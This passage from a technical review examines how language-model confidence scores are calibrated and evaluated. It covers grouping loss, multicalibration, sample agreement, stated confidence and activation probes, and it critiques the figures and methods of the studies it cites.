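| LLaMA-13B, SelfCheckGPT, birth years | 0.322 | 0.155 | 0.133 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
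| Mixtral-8x7B, SelfCheckGPT, composers | 0.270 | 0.157 | 0.146 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| LLaMA-7B, stated confidence, founders | 0.528 | 0.132 | 0.131 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT, birth years | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The eight curves had a lower Brier score than the single curve in all 17 combinations that Chen and colleagues tested. The single curve had already removed nearly all of the calibration error, so the gain must come from a lower refinement loss. The new scores therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better than any function of the old score that isotonic regression could fit. Chen and colleagues don't report AUROC, so the effect on ranking is unknown.

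Most of the improvement still came from correcting the scale. The single curve lowered the Brier score by 0.24 on average, and the eight curves lowered it by only another 0.01. This additional gain ranged from an average of 0.002 on founders to 0.019 on composers. For Mistral-7B's stated confidence on composers, the eight curves removed more than a fifth of the loss left after ordinary recalibration.

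The Brier scores can also be used to check the estimator. For LLaMA-13B on birth years, the estimated grouping loss fell by 0.019 and the Brier score by 0.022. For Mixtral on composers, the Brier score fell by 0.011, although the estimated grouping loss had been only 0.003. This can happen because the estimate is a lower bound.

Comparisons before and after recalibration are less reliable. For LLaMA-7B on composers, the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.023 for the raw score to 0.044 after recalibration with a single isotonic curve. Isotonic regression can add grouping loss by merging scores, but the Brier score and calibration error together suggest that it added only about 0.003 here. The rest of the rise is probably existing loss that the tree had missed in the raw score.

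The tree's features could predict correctness without any confidence score, for example if the model is more accurate on famous songs than on obscure ones. The evaluation lacks a baseline that gives every answer the average accuracy of its group. That baseline would have shown how much of the improved score still came from the original confidence score.

Chen and colleagues used a model to mark each answer by judging whether the reference fact implied it. They checked 50 of these judgements by hand and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. If the marking model made more mistakes on, say, names with several spellings, some of those mistakes would appear in the audit as grouping loss.

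Answers can also be grouped by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3 is calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, is overconfident in all of them. A single calibration map fitted to LLaMA3's answers in a mix of languages would tend to make its English answers underconfident and leave the others overconfident.

### Predicting errors with a second model

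An auditor can also train a second model to predict the errors directly. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, analyse this approach, which they call loss prediction. It starts from the fact that every score implies an estimate of its own loss. If an answer has a score of 0.7 and that is its true chance of being right, its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second model has an advantage if its estimates come closer to the actual losses:

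Adv = E[(L − S(1 − S))²] − E[(L − L̂)²],

where L = (S − Y)² is the actual loss and L̂ the second model's estimate.

If the second model receives only the score, an advantage indicates an error of scale, which recalibration can correct. If it also receives the question and has an advantage over a well-recalibrated score, that score omits relevant information in the question. Gollakota and colleagues add that the second model may have information that was unavailable to the first. For example, a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier also has its patients' medical histories.

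Since Y is 0 or 1, the loss can be rewritten as

L = S(1 − S) + (Y − S)(1 − 2S).

The first term is the score's own estimate. To improve on it, the second model has to predict Y − S, which means finding answers that are more or less likely to be right than their scores imply.

The test cannot detect grouping loss at a score of 0.5, because the factor 1 − 2S is zero there and the squared error is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. The test is also weak near that point. In the 1,000-question example, signal A is recalibrated to 0.70, which implies an expected loss of 0.21 for every question. A second model that could recognise the two groups, with accuracies of 95% and 45%, would predict losses of 0.11 and 0.31. Its advantage would be only 0.01, even though the differences it found amount to a grouping loss of 0.0625.

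The problem goes away if the second model predicts whether the answer is right. The natural measure is then the original score's Brier score minus the second model's, which is the full 0.0625 in the example. If the original score is well recalibrated, this difference is another lower bound on its grouping loss, because the second model's expected Brier score can't be lower than the irreducible uncertainty.

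Rabanser and Papernot ran a similar test on image classifiers. Throughout training, they fitted a small network to the classifier's internal features to predict its errors, and compared the predictions with one minus the classifier's top probability. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, the small network's advantage over both the raw and the temperature-scaled probability grew substantially. It hardly grew when the confidence came from an ensemble of five networks. On pictures of 196 car models, only the ensemble left little room for improvement. Temperature scaling had therefore not supplied the information the small network found. But their plots show the change in advantage since the first round of training, so a confidence score that the small network beat by a large but constant margin would look as good as one it never beat.

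### Calibration within many groups

Loss prediction is closely related to multicalibration, a requirement that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 in work on fairness. Ordinary calibration requires the average of Y − S to be zero among all answers with a given score. Multicalibration also requires it to be close to zero within every group in a large collection. In its general form, the condition is

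| E[(Y − S) · w(X)] | ≤ α for every w in the collection,

where w assigns each input a weight between −1 and 1 and α is a small tolerance. A group is the special case in which w is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else.

The groups may overlap. A question about an obscure Chinese composer belongs to the groups for China, composers and obscure people, so fitting one curve per group, as Chen and colleagues did, would give it three different scores. The usual procedure finds a group whose scores are too high or too low on average, shifts them by that average error, and repeats. If the group contains a share g of all answers and the average error is r, the shift lowers the Brier score by g·r². The process must end because the Brier score can't fall below zero. For signal A at 0.70, two shifts of 0.25, one up and one down, each remove 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.03125, and together they remove the whole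 0.0625.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that a loss predictor with an advantage exists only if multicalibration fails. Let D be the difference between the second model's estimate and the score's own. Expanding the squares gives

Adv = 2 · E[(Y − S)(1 − 2S)D] − E[D²] ≤ 2 · E[(Y − S)(1 − 2S)D].

So the correlation between the weight (1 − 2S)D and the score's errors is at least half the advantage. Conversely, suppose a weight (1 − 2S)·c(X), with c between −1 and 1, has a correlation of α with the errors. Then adding α·c(X) to the score's own estimate gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least α². In the experiments, the advantage rose with the multicalibration error and was larger in groups with worse calibration.

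Calibration within groups also limits ranking errors. The ranking term from the proofs is the difference in accuracy between A*(c), the best possible selection of a share c of the answers, and A(c), the selection with the highest scores. Since the average score in A(c) is at least as high as in A*(c),

ε_rank(c) ≤ E[Q − S | A*(c)] − E[Q − S | A(c)].

If the average score is within two percentage points of the accuracy in both selections, the operator loses at most four points of accuracy by using the score. For signal A at half coverage, the right-hand side is 0.25 − 0, which is exactly what the operator loses. The difficulty is that nobody knows A*(c), so the collection of groups has to be rich enough to include it or something close to it. (Rabanser and Papernot publish a similar bound, but their proof drops a division by c, so it doesn't establish the result when only a small share of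 answers is released.)

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies multicalibration to language models. Dey and colleagues instead look for leftover errors without listing any groups. They take pairs of answers to different questions, multiply the two values of Y − S, and weight the product by how similar the answers' features are. The average of these weighted products is positive if the scores for similar answers tend to err in the same direction. In the example with minutes and hours, Y − S is −0.8 for every answer that confuses the units and +0.2 for every other answer. The measure of similarity determines which errors the test can find.

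The test treats each question, rather than each answer, as an independent observation, because several answers to one question often share a mistake. Counting those answers as separate evidence would make chance patterns look real.

### Calibrators that read more than the score

Once an audit has found information that the confidence score leaves out, an engineer can supply it to the calibrator. Several methods do this, and they differ in what information they use to fit the calibrator and what they use when applying it.

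| Method | Fitted to | Reads in use | Can separate answers with the same raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, isotonic regression | Correctness labels | Raw score | No |
| Probe-anchored isotonic calibration | A probe's predictions | Raw score | No |
| Reconfidencing | Correctness labels | Raw score and the model's representation of the question | Yes |
| CUE | Correctness labels | Raw score and a text embedding | Yes |
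| Adaptive temperature scaling | Reference answers | Logits and internal state at each token | Yes |

Probe-anchored isotonic calibration, by Dey and colleagues, addresses a shortage of labels. An operator trains a probe on labelled questions from one field, runs it on unlabelled questions from another, and fits an isotonic curve that maps the raw score to the probe's predictions. After that, the system needs only the curve and the raw score. This is useful when the system can read just one number per answer, or when the probe takes too much compute to run every time.

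The probe doesn't have to be good at telling answers apart, because its errors matter only if they fail to cancel out among answers with the same raw score. In the example with minutes and hours, a probe that predicted 0.8 for everything would produce the best possible curve. A perfect probe would produce the same curve, since the curve can give only one value to answers with the same score. Dey and colleagues found in their experiments that richer predictors could improve confidence estimates, but that reducing their output to a function of the old score could lose the gain. Extra information therefore improves discrimination only if the calibrator has access to it when scoring a new answer.

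Li and colleagues introduced CUE in 2025. According to Srey and colleagues, it learns from labelled answers to correct an uncertainty score, using text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from BERT, an older language model. The version of Truth Anchoring that combines two scores works on the same principle.

Giving a calibration method more inputs doesn't guarantee a better result. In tests by Lamb and colleagues on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a single fitted temperature beat adaptive temperature scaling on both calibration and AUROC.

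These methods are post-hoc calibration in the sense engineers usually mean, because they leave the language model unchanged and fit a small component after training. But a calibrator that gives different values to two answers with the same raw score has used other information, so its output is more accurately called a new signal. The raw score may contribute little to that signal, which an engineer can check by refitting the calibrator without it. If the results barely change, the calibrator is relying on its other inputs rather than correcting the weak score.

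### What the extra information costs

The first cost is labels. Suppose an engineer has n labelled answers with about the same score and an overall accuracy of C, and considers splitting them into two equal groups. If the groups' accuracies differ by d, the split lowers the expected Brier score by d²/4. But each accuracy now rests on half as many labels, which adds an expected error of about C(1 − C)/n. The split therefore pays only if

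d > 2 · √(C(1 − C)/n).

At an accuracy of 70%, the groups have to differ by more than nine percentage points with 100 labels, and by more than 18 with 25 labels.

This may explain where reconfidencing failed. Chen and colleagues also tried it with LLaMA-13B on four smaller sets of 817 to 1,000 questions. It helped slightly on SciQ and TriviaQA, but the Brier score worsened from 0.19 with one curve to 0.21 with eight on TruthfulQA, and from 0.15 to 0.16 on a set of medical questions. They conclude that the method suits questions about particular entities and not open-ended ones. Overfitting may also be a cause. If they split these sets in the same way as the large ones, each of the eight curves had only 50 to 60 labels, compared with about 600 in the main experiment. Calibration error was higher with eight curves on all four sets. It was also slightly higher in 13 of the 17 combinations in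 the main experiment, where the gain from better separation outweighed it.

A few groups can be enough to get most of the improvement in Brier score. In a separate run with LLaMA-13B on composers, the score was 0.153 with one curve, 0.133 with two groups, 0.130 with eight and 0.129 with 64. The calibration error more than doubled between eight groups and 64.

Grouping by nationality or gender makes an audit easy to understand, but the system can use these groups only if it knows these facts about every new question. A decision tree finds its own groups, which usually separate the answers better but have no obvious meaning. Chen and colleagues found that the tree's groups also improved calibration across nationalities and levels of popularity, although the tree hadn't received either feature. Their method needs the model's internal representation of each question, which many commercial providers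 don't release.

A richer calibrator can easily do worse than the score it replaces, so Dey and colleagues propose testing it before adoption. The test works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, grows with each labelled question where the new score has a lower squared error than the old one, and shrinks with each where it has a higher one. If the new score is no better than the old one, the expected stake can't grow, so the chance that it ends at 20 or more is at most 5%. An operator who tests several candidates at once multiplies the required stake by the number of candidates.

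In 47,400 replays on recorded data, this rule adopted a score with a lower error on separate test data in 43% of cases, compared with 15% for a more conventional statistical bound. But Dey and colleagues found that a lower squared error didn't always lead to better decisions about which answers to send for review, so an operator who wants the new score for that purpose should test those decisions directly.

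## Comparisons of signals taken from a model's outputs

An operator who receives only text from a commercial service cannot use a calibrator that needs the model's internal representation of a question. The operator can still choose among several confidence scores for the same model. Some require one answer per question and others require ten, and these scores can rank the same answers quite differently.

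### How each signal works and where it fails

| Signal | Calculation | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average probability of the tokens written | None | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Number the model writes next to its answer | A few tokens | Text |
| Hedging language | A second model rates how certain the wording sounds | At least one call to the second model | Text |
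| Agreement | Share of samples that give the same answer | One full answer per extra sample | Text |
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of samples with the same meaning | Extra answers and a model to group them | Text |

The usual token-probability score is the exponential of the average log-probability. Averaging keeps length alone from lowering an answer's score, but it also reduces the influence of the tokens that matter. If a model writes 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, and one of them is the letter of its chosen option, the score is 0.950. If the model had instead split its probability evenly between two options, giving that letter a probability of 0.5, the score would have been 0.944.

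Token probabilities also depend on wording. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. The model gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under an equivalent prompt. The probability of the most likely phrase changes, but the total for the shared meaning is 0.60 both times. An engineer who scores only the phrase the model wrote will mistake uncertainty about wording for uncertainty about the patient.

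Adding up the probabilities of synonymous phrases can help. Dixon had a model classify 200 short market commentaries into four categories, and compared the summed probabilities of each category's phrases with probabilities the same model wrote as numbers. The summed probabilities gave 88.5% accuracy, against 81.5% for the written ones, and their Brier score was 0.144 lower. Part of the difference in Brier score reflects better classification rather than better confidence, and the test covers one narrow task with a fixed list of phrases. Nobody can list every paraphrase of an open-ended answer in advance, so semantic entropy uses sampled answers.

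Stated confidence needs no such list, but models tend to write the same few high numbers. With hedging language, the model doesn't have to state a number. A second model reads words such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" and rates how confident the answer sounds. This fails if the first model sounds as certain when it is guessing as when it knows the answer.

Agreement and semantic entropy both measure whether the model would give the same answer again, but they treat answers outside the largest group differently. If ten samples fall into groups of six and four, the largest share is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67. If they fall into one group of six and four single answers, the largest share is still 0.6, but the entropy is 1.23. Entropy therefore measures how widely the answers spread, though it gives the same value to every answer to a question, including one from the smallest group.

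Neither can detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) drew 20 answers to each question from five open models. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the largest group of matching answers held 88% of the samples on average, but only 56% of the answers were right, so many wrong answers must have had nearly unanimous support. A calibration map can lower the confidence of all unanimous answers together, but it can't separate the wrong ones from the right ones. Experiments by Lamb and colleagues suggest that raising the sampling temperature sometimes breaks up false agreement, but this requires new samples.

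### Eighty models on the same questions

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest comparison, covering 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. Each model was given the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. One prompt asked for a short explanation, the letter of the answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged wording where the model was unsure, so token probability, stated confidence and hedging language could all be computed from the same response. To score hedging, Tao and colleagues removed the stated number and had Llama 4 Maverick rate the remaining text.

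Each cell below gives the figures for stated confidence, token probability and hedging language, in that order.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 / 0.579 / 0.356 | 0.526 / 0.570 / 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 0.361 / 0.366 / 0.334 | 0.599 / 0.539 / 0.755 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 63.5% | 0.243 / 0.214 / 0.252 | 0.712 / 0.698 / 0.781 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.228 / 0.149 / 0.218 | 0.689 / 0.688 / 0.705 |
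| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 84.1% | 0.099 / 0.042 / 0.092 | 0.733 / 0.791 / 0.726 |
| Grok-3-beta | 77.4% | 0.081 / 0.164 / 0.097 | 0.790 / 0.703 / 0.774 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 / 0.074 / 0.166 | 0.748 / 0.684 / 0.748 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91.5% | 0.075 / 0.219 / 0.064 | 0.578 / 0.640 / 0.601 |

For GPT-4.1, token probability has by far the lowest ECE but also the lowest AUROC, so choosing a signal by ECE would again select the one that ranks answers worst.

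Most of the variation in the ECE of stated confidence comes from differences in accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and its ECE add up to its average confidence. For these eight models, the sum lies between 0.81 and 0.99, while accuracy ranges from 0.25 to 0.92. So the weak models have a large ECE mainly because their stated confidence is nearly the same as that of the strong models, as Shen also found.

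High accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. Phi-4-reasoning was right far more often than GPT-4.1-nano, but all three of its signals separated right from wrong answers less well. Across the 80 models, Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the ECE and the AUROC of the hedging score. (Their own example of accuracy and uncertainty coming apart is Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode, which they describe as only 67% accurate but with excellent confidence scores. Their full results list its accuracy as 88.0%, so it doesn't illustrate the point.)

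The accuracies of reasoning models may not be comparable with those of other models. Tao and colleagues dropped every response from which they couldn't extract both an answer and its confidence, 17% of responses on average, and reasoning models often reached the length limit before answering. If this happened mostly on hard questions, the reasoning models were scored on easier questions than the other models.

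Tao and colleagues recommend hedging language, which had the best average ECE and AUROC of the three signals. Its lead in AUROC comes from the weaker models. Among models with at least 75% accuracy, stated confidence and hedging language both average an AUROC just under 0.75. For Qwen3-0.6B, stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.526 and hedging language has 0.763. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often ignore the instructions or give muddled responses, to which the rating model assigns low confidence. Such responses are frequently wrong, so the score may be useful, but in these cases it measures how coherent the response is, not doubt that the small model expressed.

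Another possible reason is that the rating model may give a lower score when it detects a mistake, even though it is instructed to judge only how certain the response sounds. It is given the question and the explanation as well as the hedges, and it is much more capable than most of the models it rates. If it does lower scores for mistakes, the operator is paying for a second model to assess the answer itself.

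For the Qwen3 models, Tao and colleagues also drew ten extra samples per question and measured how many agreed with the original answer. With the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, clearly above the 0.705 for hedging language. They call the gain in AUROC marginal, which is true of the models with four and eight billion parameters. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.628.

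### More samples in reasoning models

Generating ten samples takes a lot of compute when each one contains thousands of tokens of reasoning. Del and colleagues measured the gain from each additional sample, using three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1) on 17 question sets. They generated ten responses to each question, repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of them, and scored the most common answer in each draw in three ways. Agreement was the answer's share of the draw, stated confidence was the average number given by the samples that chose it, and the combined score was the mean of the two. The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over models and question sets.

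| Questions | Score | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
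| Humanities and other | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, a simple average of the two scores with two samples gave a better ranking than either score alone with eight.

This is partly because agreement between two samples can take only two values, 1 if they match and 0.5 if they don't. The AUROC is then ½ plus half the difference between how often the samples match on right answers and how often they match on wrong ones. The AUROC of 0.706 in mathematics therefore corresponds to a difference of about 41 percentage points. This is a strong signal, but all answers within the matching group are tied, as are all those within the non-matching group. Averaging agreement with stated confidence breaks the ties. As long as stated confidence stays above 0.5, the average ranks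 answers by agreement first and by stated confidence second. For example, an answer on which the samples match, with a stated confidence of 0.6, scores 0.80, while one on which they don't match scores at most 0.75, even with a stated confidence of 1.0.

The combination also works because the two scores often disagree about which answers are doubtful. Del and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the scores was low with few samples and rose with more. It was lowest in mathematics, where combining the scores helped most. Performance was about the same across different weightings and fell only when one score had almost no weight.

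The combined score is a new signal, not a recalibration of either part. It still needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a probability, and Del and colleagues do not report its calibration error.

The average result reverses in some subjects. With eight samples, agreement ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence in physics and engineering, and much better in law (0.668 against 0.594). It also ranked them better on AIME, a mathematics competition, but those figures are unstable because the set has only 60 problems. The published intervals account for random variation in which of the ten responses were drawn, but not for the choice of questions, so they understate the uncertainty for a set that small.

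### Scores with too few levels

Even when a score ranks answers well, ties limit the choice of thresholds. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* counts the distinct thresholds, or levels, that a score offers. It tests nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions, with 25 usable pairs of model and question set. Stated confidence had a median of six levels, and in the median pair 58% of the answers shared the most common level. GPT-4o-mini had two levels on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-5-nano had only one level because it gave practically the same confidence to every answer.

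A company that releases answers by score threshold must release or withhold all answers with the same score. Suppose 58% of answers score 0.95, another 30% score 0.90, and the company has enough reviewers to check 30% of answers. It would like to release the other 70%, but a threshold of 0.95 releases 58% and a threshold of 0.90 releases 88%. Recalibration can merge score levels but can't add any.

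Asking for three decimals, the obvious remedy, added noise and made the ranking worse in all six pairs on which the study tried it. The study measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which describes how well a score separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. In one pair this area fell from 0.936 to 0.580, while a random score would have reached about 0.62 or more.

Asking more questions adds usable levels. One method asked the model ten narrower questions about each case, such as whether a passage explicitly supports the answer, and combined the ten replies with a logistic regression fitted to labelled cases. This raised the median number of levels from 6 to 228 and cut the share of answers on the most common level from 58% to 3%. GPT-5-nano still had only one level on all three sets.

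More levels didn't mean a better ranking. The ten questions separated "yes" from "no" cases better than stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 pairs. Ten paraphrases of the original question, combined in the same way, did so in 9. Stated confidence had the better area under the risk-coverage curve, which, unlike the yes/no comparison, measures right against wrong answers, in 12 pairs, and the ten questions did in 10. The gains were mainly in weak models, such as Llama-3.1-8B on MNLI, and some strong models got worse. The ten calls per case are therefore worthwhile only for an operator who needs fine control over how many answers to release.

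Token probabilities require only a single call, but they were available for only two of the nine models. For those two, between 65% and 94% of the answers had a confidence above 0.99, so nearly all of them fell between the last few thresholds on a grid with steps of about 0.005. Temperature scaling spread the confidences out, and for GPT-4o-mini, the share of answers that the operator could release with at most 5% errors rose from 0–5% to 63–75%. The scaling didn't change the order of the answers, so an operator who could set thresholds to any number of decimals would have achieved the same coverage without it. Recalibration here made an existing ranking easier to use in a system with coarse settings.

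### The same recalibration for three signals

Yeh and colleagues recalibrated three signals for the same answers, which helps show how much the choice of signal matters once the scores are calibrated. For each question from MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, they grouped the 20 samples by meaning and took an answer from the largest group. They computed three scores for that answer, one from its wording, one from the token probabilities in the group and one from the group's share of the samples. They fitted the same kinds of calibration map to each score on the first 30% of every question set and tested them on the rest. The table shows averages over all five models and three question sets.

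| Signal | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.55 | 0.280 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 0.114 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.262 | 0.102 | 0.085 | 0.090 |
| Agreement | 0.65 | 0.267 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.065 |

The three signals were about equally miscalibrated before Platt scaling, which removed 78% of the calibration error for agreement, 68% for token probability and 61% for wording.

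The theory predicts that a signal with better discrimination will have a lower Brier score after recalibration, but Yeh and colleagues don't report that comparison. Better discrimination doesn't necessarily make a signal easier to calibrate, since even a constant score can have an ECE of zero.

The way they measure calibration may explain the order. They treat the confidence in each answer as a distribution, for example over the impressions of different readers, and use a version of ECE that counts every value in it. Their maps shift the distribution's average but leave its concentration unchanged. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and for every answer half of the readers perceive a confidence of 0.6 and half perceive 0.8. The average confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but this version of ECE is 0.10. The wording scores had the widest distributions, so some of their remaining error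 probably comes from disagreement among the raters.

The next step of the experiment tests the theory better. Yeh and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer with phrases that matched the answer's recalibrated confidence, such as "I believe" or "without a doubt", and then rated the new wording. The table gives the AUROC of the wording before and after the rewrite. The last column gives the AUROC when the original model was prompted to hedge its own answers.

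| Questions | Original | Rewritten from wording | Rewritten from token probability | Rewritten from agreement | Asked to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.513 | 0.533 | 0.560 | 0.636 | 0.565 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.498 | 0.488 | 0.557 | 0.588 | 0.521 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.664 | 0.627 |

Recalibrating the wording score and writing it back into the answer improved calibration but barely changed the AUROC. The AUROC rose when the hedges came from token probabilities, and rose most when they came from agreement. This is expected from the proofs, because both signals gave the reader information that the original wording lacked. The differences on TruthfulQA are small compared with the variation among the five models, so the clearest evidence comes from the other two datasets.

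The best signal required 20 answers to each question and a model to group them, and an AUROC of 0.65 is still modest.

### Why the order of the signals changes

Tao and colleagues found hedging language to be the best of three signals, but Yeh and colleagues, a team with mostly the same members, found it to be the worst of three. The difference is partly due to the prompts. Tao and colleagues asked for hedges and an explanation, whereas the original answers in Yeh and colleagues' later study were at most one sentence long, and on MMLU they were a single letter, which cannot express doubt.

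That can't be the whole reason, because the AUROC on MMLU was only 0.565 even when the prompt asked for hedges. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which were in both studies, had reached 0.755 and 0.732 on MMLU-Pro in the larger comparison. The raters in the later study saw only one sentence, without the question or any reasoning. The question sets also differ, but the contrast supports the suspicion that the rating model in the larger comparison was partly judging the answers themselves.

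The term "token probability" also covers different scores. The average token probability over a whole explanation mostly reflects how predictable the prose is. The probability of "yes" as the first token of the reply reflects a direct choice between two answers, and in the granularity study it ranked cases slightly better than stated confidence did.

Changing a model can improve how well a signal ranks answers while making the signal's scale less accurate. Tao and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models before and after post-training and report that it improved calibration and discrimination for all three signals, but their detailed figures are less uniform. For token probability, ECE worsened in all six models, while AUROC improved in five. In the 30-billion-parameter model, ECE rose from 0.253 to 0.269 and AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.733.

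Long reasoning seems to weaken agreement as a signal. Del and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in gpt-oss-20b using the same number of tokens. Agreement ranked answers markedly better with short reasoning, while stated confidence remained a strong signal with long reasoning. This is possibly because considering several solutions within one response can resolve some of the uncertainty that would otherwise lead to different answers across responses. Small changes in how a model is asked to state its confidence also matter. Across six ways of obtaining the number, the AUROC in mathematics ranged from 0.676 to 0.738, and the best method for mathematics wasn't the best for the sciences or the humanities.

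Every signal works better in some subjects than in others. Tao and colleagues report AUROCs more than 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. This may be because calculation errors vary between attempts and leave traces in the reasoning, whereas a model that has learned a false fact can repeat it fluently every time. Neither study tests this explanation. The mix of easy and hard questions may also contribute, since difficulty alone produced a high AUROC in the simulation by Xia and colleagues.

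The ranking of signals in these studies may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. The largest models that Tao and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before. Del and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues used open models with at most 31 billion parameters, and the commercial models in the granularity study were small versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano. An operator with a few hundred labelled answers can check the ranking for one system by fitting the same calibration map to each candidate signal and comparing their Brier scores and AUROCs on held-out answers.

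## Evidence from internal activations

When a confidence score ranks answers badly, the model may contain no information about which ones are right. Or its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, may contain this information but the score doesn't reflect it. An operator can address the second problem, for example by building a score from the activations. Researchers use probes to tell the two cases apart.

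### How to build a correctness probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the model and a token, such as the last token of the question or of the answer.
2. Run the unchanged model on a set of questions and save the activations at that point. Each answer then has a list of numbers h, usually a few thousand long.
3. Mark every answer as right or wrong.
4. Fit a small classifier that predicts the mark from h. Most studies use a logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b), with one weight per activation and an offset.
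5. Compute the AUROC of p on questions that played no part in the fitting.

A probe on a token at the end of the question gives every answer to that question the same score, because the model hasn't written anything yet. At the end of the answer, the score can also depend on what the model wrote. *LUMOS* (2026) fits a separate logistic regression at each layer and keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. Choosing the layer on the test questions would overstate the result.

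*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) traces the method to Kadavath and colleagues, who in 2022 used a model's hidden state to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to detect false statements. In 2024 Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. These probes don't need answers labelled for correctness, and once trained they need only a single reading of the activations instead of repeated sampling. In 2025 Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was concentrated in the tokens that contain the exact answer, and that a model could encode the right answer while writing a wrong one.

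### Probes and output scores side by side

Claiming that a model encodes more than its output shows requires a comparison with the best score available from that output. Three studies make this comparison on different tasks. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) uses models that check logical conclusions and the end points of paths on a grid. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) covers models that write code. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses factual multiple-choice questions.

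| Model and task | Output score | AUROC, output | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | Yes–no margin | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | Yes–no margin | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | Yes–no margin | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, short paths | Yes–no margin | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, longer paths | Yes–no margin | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| DiffuCoder-7B, code | Token entropy | 0.838 | 0.842 |
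| Qwen2.5-Coder, code | Log-probability | 0.703 | 0.677 |
| Gemma 3 27B, facts | Rescaled probability | 0.62 | 0.59 |

In most rows the probe gains little or nothing, but the figures aren't all comparable. In the logic and path tests, AUROC measures how well a score separates true statements from false ones, not the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The DiffuCoder result is based on only 19 problems. For Gemma, the supplement to Kumaran and colleagues' paper gives the output score an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.62, so the size of the difference between the probe and the output score is uncertain.

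The logic test shows that information can be lost when a model's logits are turned into an answer. Villuri and colleagues gave each model a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and told it to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers carried no information about validity. Its output logits did carry some, because the margin (the logit for YES minus the logit for NO) was usually higher for valid conclusions. But the margin was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, so the model always chose YES.

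Moving the threshold from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy to 81.0% on logical structures not used in the fit. Platt scaling did no better. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect (81.4%), because they moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and left most of the ranking unchanged. The problem here was scale, and recalibration could correct most of it without access to the activations.

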